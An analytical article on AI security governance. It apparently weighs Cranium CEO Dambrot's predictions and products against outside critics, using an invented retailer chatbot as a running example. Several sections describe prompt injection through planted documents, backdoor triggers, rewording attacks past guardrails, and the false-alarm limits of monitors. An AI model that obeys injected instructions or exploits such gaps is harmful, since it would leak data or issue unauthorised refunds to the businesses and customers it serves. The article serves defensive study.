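| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring |
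| August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in certain regulated products |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for regulated products.

Dambrot's 18-month estimate was close, since the first bans took effect about sixteen months after the interview. His six-month estimate was wrong for most companies. Even on the original timetable, the rules for high-risk uses would arrive almost three years after he spoke.

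His short-term prediction about the United States was more accurate. He expected new executive orders within about a month, and President Biden signed a broad order on AI on 30 October 2023. But the order mainly directed federal agencies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so companies still had no federal requirement to list their AI.

Dambrot also forecast security problems, and these have become more common. According to SureCloud (2026), which sells compliance software, IBM's 2026 breach report found shadow AI in 43 per cent of security incidents, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. The average cost of a breach involving shadow AI rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. These figures suggest that Dambrot was right about the danger but expected it too soon. They do not show that knowing about the AI would have allowed the companies to avoid the breaches.

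He used regulation as a reason to act, but feared that uneven rules, or "lumpy regulation", would drive development to the least regulated places. He compared the problem to privacy law, where companies deal with one European regulation and a collection of American state laws. He gave the White House some credit for bringing the large technology companies together, and wanted security companies to have a say as well.

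American states do regulate AI differently. Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI that makes important decisions about people, while a California law of 2025 covers the developers of the most powerful models. It is less clear that such differences drive development elsewhere. The AI Act covers systems that companies sell in the EU, wherever they build them, so a developer that moved to India would still have to comply to keep its European customers. Dambrot named no company that had moved. His worry is probably sincere, though, because differing rules give companies more reason to buy the compliance software that Cranium sells.

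## His proposals to find, test and monitor AI

In the June 2024 interview with Infinum, Dambrot described what a company should settle before it buys any tools. The technical steps come mostly from Cranium's product announcements, many of which quote him. The combined steps are to agree on what counts as AI, write a policy, set up a governance group, find and list the company's AI systems, work out the threats to them, test them, repair them and keep monitoring them.

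Suppose a furniture retailer has a chatbot on its website. When a customer asks about returning a sofa, software searches the company's documents for the most relevant passages and sends them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. The retailer wrote the search software but rents the model from a supplier.

### Agreeing on what to govern

Dambrot told Infinum that he had held round tables with leaders from different organisations over about a year and a half. They did not agree on what AI was, and generally did not understand what it meant inside their own organisations, so he starts with a definition. At the retailer, the marketing department might call the chatbot AI while the IT department thinks of it as a better search box. If the company adopts the IT department's view, nobody will apply the AI policy to the chatbot.

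The company sets out in the policy what it will and will not do with AI. The retailer might allow the chatbot to explain the returns policy but not to promise refunds. Dambrot told a member of Infinum's audience that "not every problem is an AI problem", and the retailer could handle refunds through an ordinary web form.

The governance group, with members from several departments, then decides who is responsible for the chatbot. Another audience member asked who should be responsible for a company's choice of language models. Dambrot said that the CISO leads AI governance in large companies about half the time, and that otherwise some combination of the head of AI and people from security, risk or privacy usually leads it. He gave no count to support the estimate.

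A company can do all this without buying anything from Cranium. Dambrot told Brett in 2023 that his team had worked with the Global Resilience Federation, KPMG and about 20 other organisations on two free-standing guides for practitioners, covering questions such as what AI governance should look like.

After these steps, the retailer has a definition, a list of permitted uses and a person in charge. The chatbot is no safer, because a rule against promising refunds does not stop the model from promising one. But testers can now check whether the chatbot follows the rule. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, researchers at the hacker conference DEF CON complained in 2025 that public testing is impossible because documentation of what AI models are supposed to do is fragmented.

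### Finding and listing the system

To find its AI, the retailer scans its code and cloud accounts. The scan should find the line of code that calls the supplier's model and the software library that searches the documents. The retailer then lists these findings in an inventory, which Cranium calls an AI bill of materials. It resembles the list of ingredients on a food packet, but Cranium's version also records who owns the system, what it is for and what it depends on.

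Code scans generally miss public chatbots and suppliers' features, and the retailer's inventory may be incomplete even for the chatbot it has found. A list of the chatbot's parts may include the returns policy without showing that forty employees and a former contractor can edit it, and so can each add text that the model reads. The inventory also goes out of date, since the supplier may replace the model without any change in the retailer's code.

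### Threat modelling and red teaming

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what damage would follow. The retailer's security team uses the inventory and a diagram of how the parts connect to produce a ranked list of things to test. For example, a customer might type instructions into the chatbot, someone with editing rights might hide instructions in a document, or the supplier's model might contain a backdoor. The team can only list attacks that someone on it has thought of.

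Red teaming shows which of these attacks work. Dambrot told Infinum that red teaming has historically been "more like penetration testing", in which a team does everything it can to break into a system and then writes a report. An AI red team also writes a report, but it has to examine every part of the AI pipeline and how the parts interact, and look for failures that involve no hacker. For example, it could get the retailer's chatbot to promise a full refund on a ten-year-old sofa without breaking into the server that runs it.

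Dambrot says the architecture of a system determines how a team should attack it. Because the retailer's chatbot looks up documents, the team should plant instructions in a test document and ask a question that makes the chatbot retrieve it. That test would be pointless on a chatbot that reads no documents. If the retailer had trained its own model, the team would also need to check where the training data came from.

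The rented model is harder to test. Dambrot says such "gray box or black box" services, whose workings the customer can barely see, need different techniques. The retailer can send the model thousands of questions and study the answers. This works well for finding common failures but is very unlikely to reveal a well-hidden backdoor. If the trigger were three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities. At a million tests a day, trying them all would take about 2,700 years.

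Software security used to have the same limitation. In *On AI Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier recommends a report that describes how the field began with black-box penetration tests about thirty years ago, then moved on to reading the code, analysing the design and judging how a company develops its software. A company that rents its AI often has to go back to black-box tests. It can ask the supplier for evidence that the other methods were used, but it has to trust what it gets.

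Dambrot wants the team to combine knowledge of security and AI. At the retailer, a security specialist would notice that too many people can edit the documents, and an AI specialist would know how to word a false passage so that the search picks it. He told Infinum he found it "very strange" that many companies talk about AI security without having an AI team. In the method Cranium calls "build attack defend", a yellow team builds, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. In 2024 the AI security, product and research teams all reported to Josh Harguess. This probably gets findings to the builders quickly, though a red team is less independent when its boss is also responsible for the product.

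When a red team reports no flaws, this shows only that the attacks it tried did not work. The DEF CON researchers concluded that red teaming alone cannot adequately protect AI systems.

### Repair and monitoring

Suppose the red team finds that a sentence hidden in a delivery document makes the chatbot give every customer a discount code. The retailer could add a guardrail that looks for instructions in documents, but an attacker might get past it with different wording. The retailer could also let fewer people edit the documents, or remove the discount codes from any material the chatbot can read, so that no wording could make it reveal them. The team then repeats the attack to check that it fails.

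Test results soon go out of date. If the retailer later lets the chatbot issue refunds, the chatbot becomes an agent, and the earlier tests are little guide to what an attacker could now do. This is a good reason to test and monitor continuously, as Dambrot emphasizes. A monitor checks the chatbot's inputs, outputs and actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

The difficulty is that attacks are rare. Suppose the chatbot receives one million prompts a day and 100 are malicious. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones gives these results:

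| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious prompts | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 |

About one alarm in 106 is real. If staff spent a minute on each alarm, they would need about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They would also see so many false alarms that they might start to dismiss the real ones.

These error rates are realistic. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, PromptGuard 2, a filter in Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, caught 97.5 per cent of the attacks in a private dataset when researchers tuned it to wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs. On the retailer's traffic, it would catch two or three more attacks a day than the invented monitor but raise just as many false alarms, so the workload would barely change. For half the alarms to be real, the invented monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500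 harmless prompts.

The retailer could block every flagged prompt automatically, but it would refuse about 10,000 harmless questions a day. A better option is to have staff check only the alarms on prompts that lead to a refund. If 10,000 harmless prompts a day lead to refunds, a 1 per cent error rate means 100 false alarms, which one person could handle. The staff would then miss attacks that extract information without involving money. A monitor that reads only customers' prompts would also miss instructions hidden in a document, because the customer's question would be harmless.

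### From proposals to products

Cranium has built products for most of the technical steps. On 6 May 2024 it launched Exposure Management, which covers threat modelling and red teaming. SiliconANGLE reported that the product follows the "observe, orient, decide and act" cycle devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Users map the places where an attacker could strike, compare the threats with the company's aims and policies, then deal with the most serious. In June 2024 Dambrot told Infinum that what Cranium learns from one client also helps protect the others.

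Detect AI followed on 22 October 2024. It uses AI and fixed rules to search a company's code for AI libraries, models and datasets. Cranium (2024) claimed that it could uncover and label all of a company's AI systems "within hours, instead of days or weeks". *Adopt and accelerate AI safety*, a page by Cranium's partner Archer, compares hours with months instead. These are the sellers' own figures, and neither company says how much code the tool searched or how many systems it missed. The claim to find all AI systems is also too strong, because the product directory CyberSecTools' *Cranium Detect AI* describes a tool that scans code repositories, and the use of public chatbots leaves no trace there.

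Still, the tool addresses a time-consuming task. Cranium said that staff at one customer, a large life sciences company it did not name, used to spend hours meeting with AI engineers or searching projects by hand to find where the company was developing its most important models.

In May 2025 Cranium launched Arena, where companies can run simulated attacks on AI systems, either automatically or with human testers. Dambrot said it let teams "move beyond passive monitoring", according to Help Net Security's *Cranium introduces AI red teaming platform* (2025). Automatic repair was still only planned, according to Cranium's announcement. The company added it in October 2025 with Arena Shield. A user describes the system, applies guardrails, repeats the attacks and exports the settings that worked.

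The same release included tools for agents and the cloud services they run on. Help Net Security's *New Cranium AI features enhance compliance, security, and agentic AI scalability* describes AgentSensor, which detects agents, the tools they use and the other agents they deal with. CloudSensor checks for unauthorised changes and reviews who has access to what, so it might catch the retailer's former contractor.

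In 2026, Cranium made two additions that moved its checks closer to where people build and run AI. It connected its tests to Weights & Biases, a service developers use to track their models. The tests run on models in the service's registry, so a model that was never registered goes untested. The results go into each model's record. Cranium also gained a monitor for agents by buying Aiceberg. CyberSecTools' *Aiceberg Guardian Agent* describes a product that records every model call, tool use and memory access, and links each input to the output that followed. If someone tricked the retailer's chatbot into paying a refund, this record could help staff find the document responsible.

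The AI Card, which Cranium launched in 2023, records how a company developed and uses an AI system and which security and compliance requirements the system meets. The company can share the card with customers or regulators, and Carahsoft's *Cranium Solutions for the Public Sector* calls it a "digital passport". The card is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and one that the retailer issued before adding refunds would describe an outdated version of the system.

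There appears to be no public, independent test of any Cranium product. A test of Detect AI would not be hard to design. An outside team could place 100 AI systems in a large body of code, then count how many the tool finds and how many ordinary programs it mislabels as AI. A test of Arena Shield would need attackers who know which guardrails it has applied and have time to work around them.

### Whether guardrails stop attackers

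Some researchers think guardrails fail against that kind of attacker. Sander Schulhoff, who ran a prompt injection competition called HackAPrompt, argued in late 2025 in Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)* that the guardrails companies buy do not work. He said there had been little harm so far only because AI agents could not yet do much damage. Agents will be able to do more damage as companies give them more to do.

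"You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain," he said on Lenny's Podcast. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the fault has gone, but a language model has no such line to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse one trick, and the attacker can then reword the trick. A guardrail that is itself a trained model has the same weakness. Even a guardrail that stops 95 per cent of attempts gives an attacker a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 20 independent tries. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, unless the company notices and closes the account.

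Schulhoff can draw on the more than 600,000 attacks that HackAPrompt collected. He also has a commercial interest. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he describes HackAPrompt as a red-teaming platform that works with leading AI laboratories, and he teaches a course on the subject. Other researchers share his view of defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, showed that most of the published defences it examined, including many that had originally seemed almost perfect, fail against attackers who adapt to them. Schulhoff co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

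His objection applies mainly to repair and monitoring. It is no reason for a company to skip the inventory or the threat model, and he agrees with Dambrot that the work takes knowledge of both AI and ordinary security. "Guardrails do not work" is also too sweeping if it means they make no difference. In the evaluation of LlamaFirewall, attacks on agents succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without it and 1.7 per cent with it. That reduction would be useful against casual attackers, but a company could not count on the same result against someone who had studied the filter.

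The best answer to Schulhoff is to accept that some attacks will get through and limit what they can achieve. OpenAI takes this approach in *Agent security in the enterprise*, its August 2026 guide for CISOs. It writes that "no single control layer can determine that an action is safe" and calls instructions to the model a weak defence on their own. It recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its task and placing each control as close as possible to the harm it should prevent.

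At the retailer, the payment system could reject any refund above $50 and stop after $2,000 a day until a manager approves more. An attacker with complete control of the chatbot could then steal at most $2,000 a day in refunds. These limits differ from a guardrail because the payment system does not process the conversation, so nothing written there can change them. OpenAI calls the harm that remains possible after such controls the "effective blast radius".

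Money is easier to protect in this way than information. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send one on its own, but it has already read the records and might disclose them in another way. The retailer should therefore let the chatbot see only the orders of the customer who is logged in. The retailer also needs a way to stop the chatbot and a separate way to cancel its access, because a stopped agent's access tokens may still work elsewhere.

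OpenAI's checklist starts with an inventory, as Dambrot's technical steps do, but OpenAI's also covers what data each agent can reach and what actions it can take. The retailer can use this to decide which agent to deal with first. OpenAI also warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight, so overly strict limits could create more shadow AI.

OpenAI sells agents and wants companies to feel safe using them, and its guide contains no measurements of how much harm these controls prevent. The reasoning is still sound for payments, where anyone can check that the limit holds. It helps less when a chatbot's words cause the harm, because a chatbot with no access to payments can still give a customer a made-up refund policy, as Air Canada's did.
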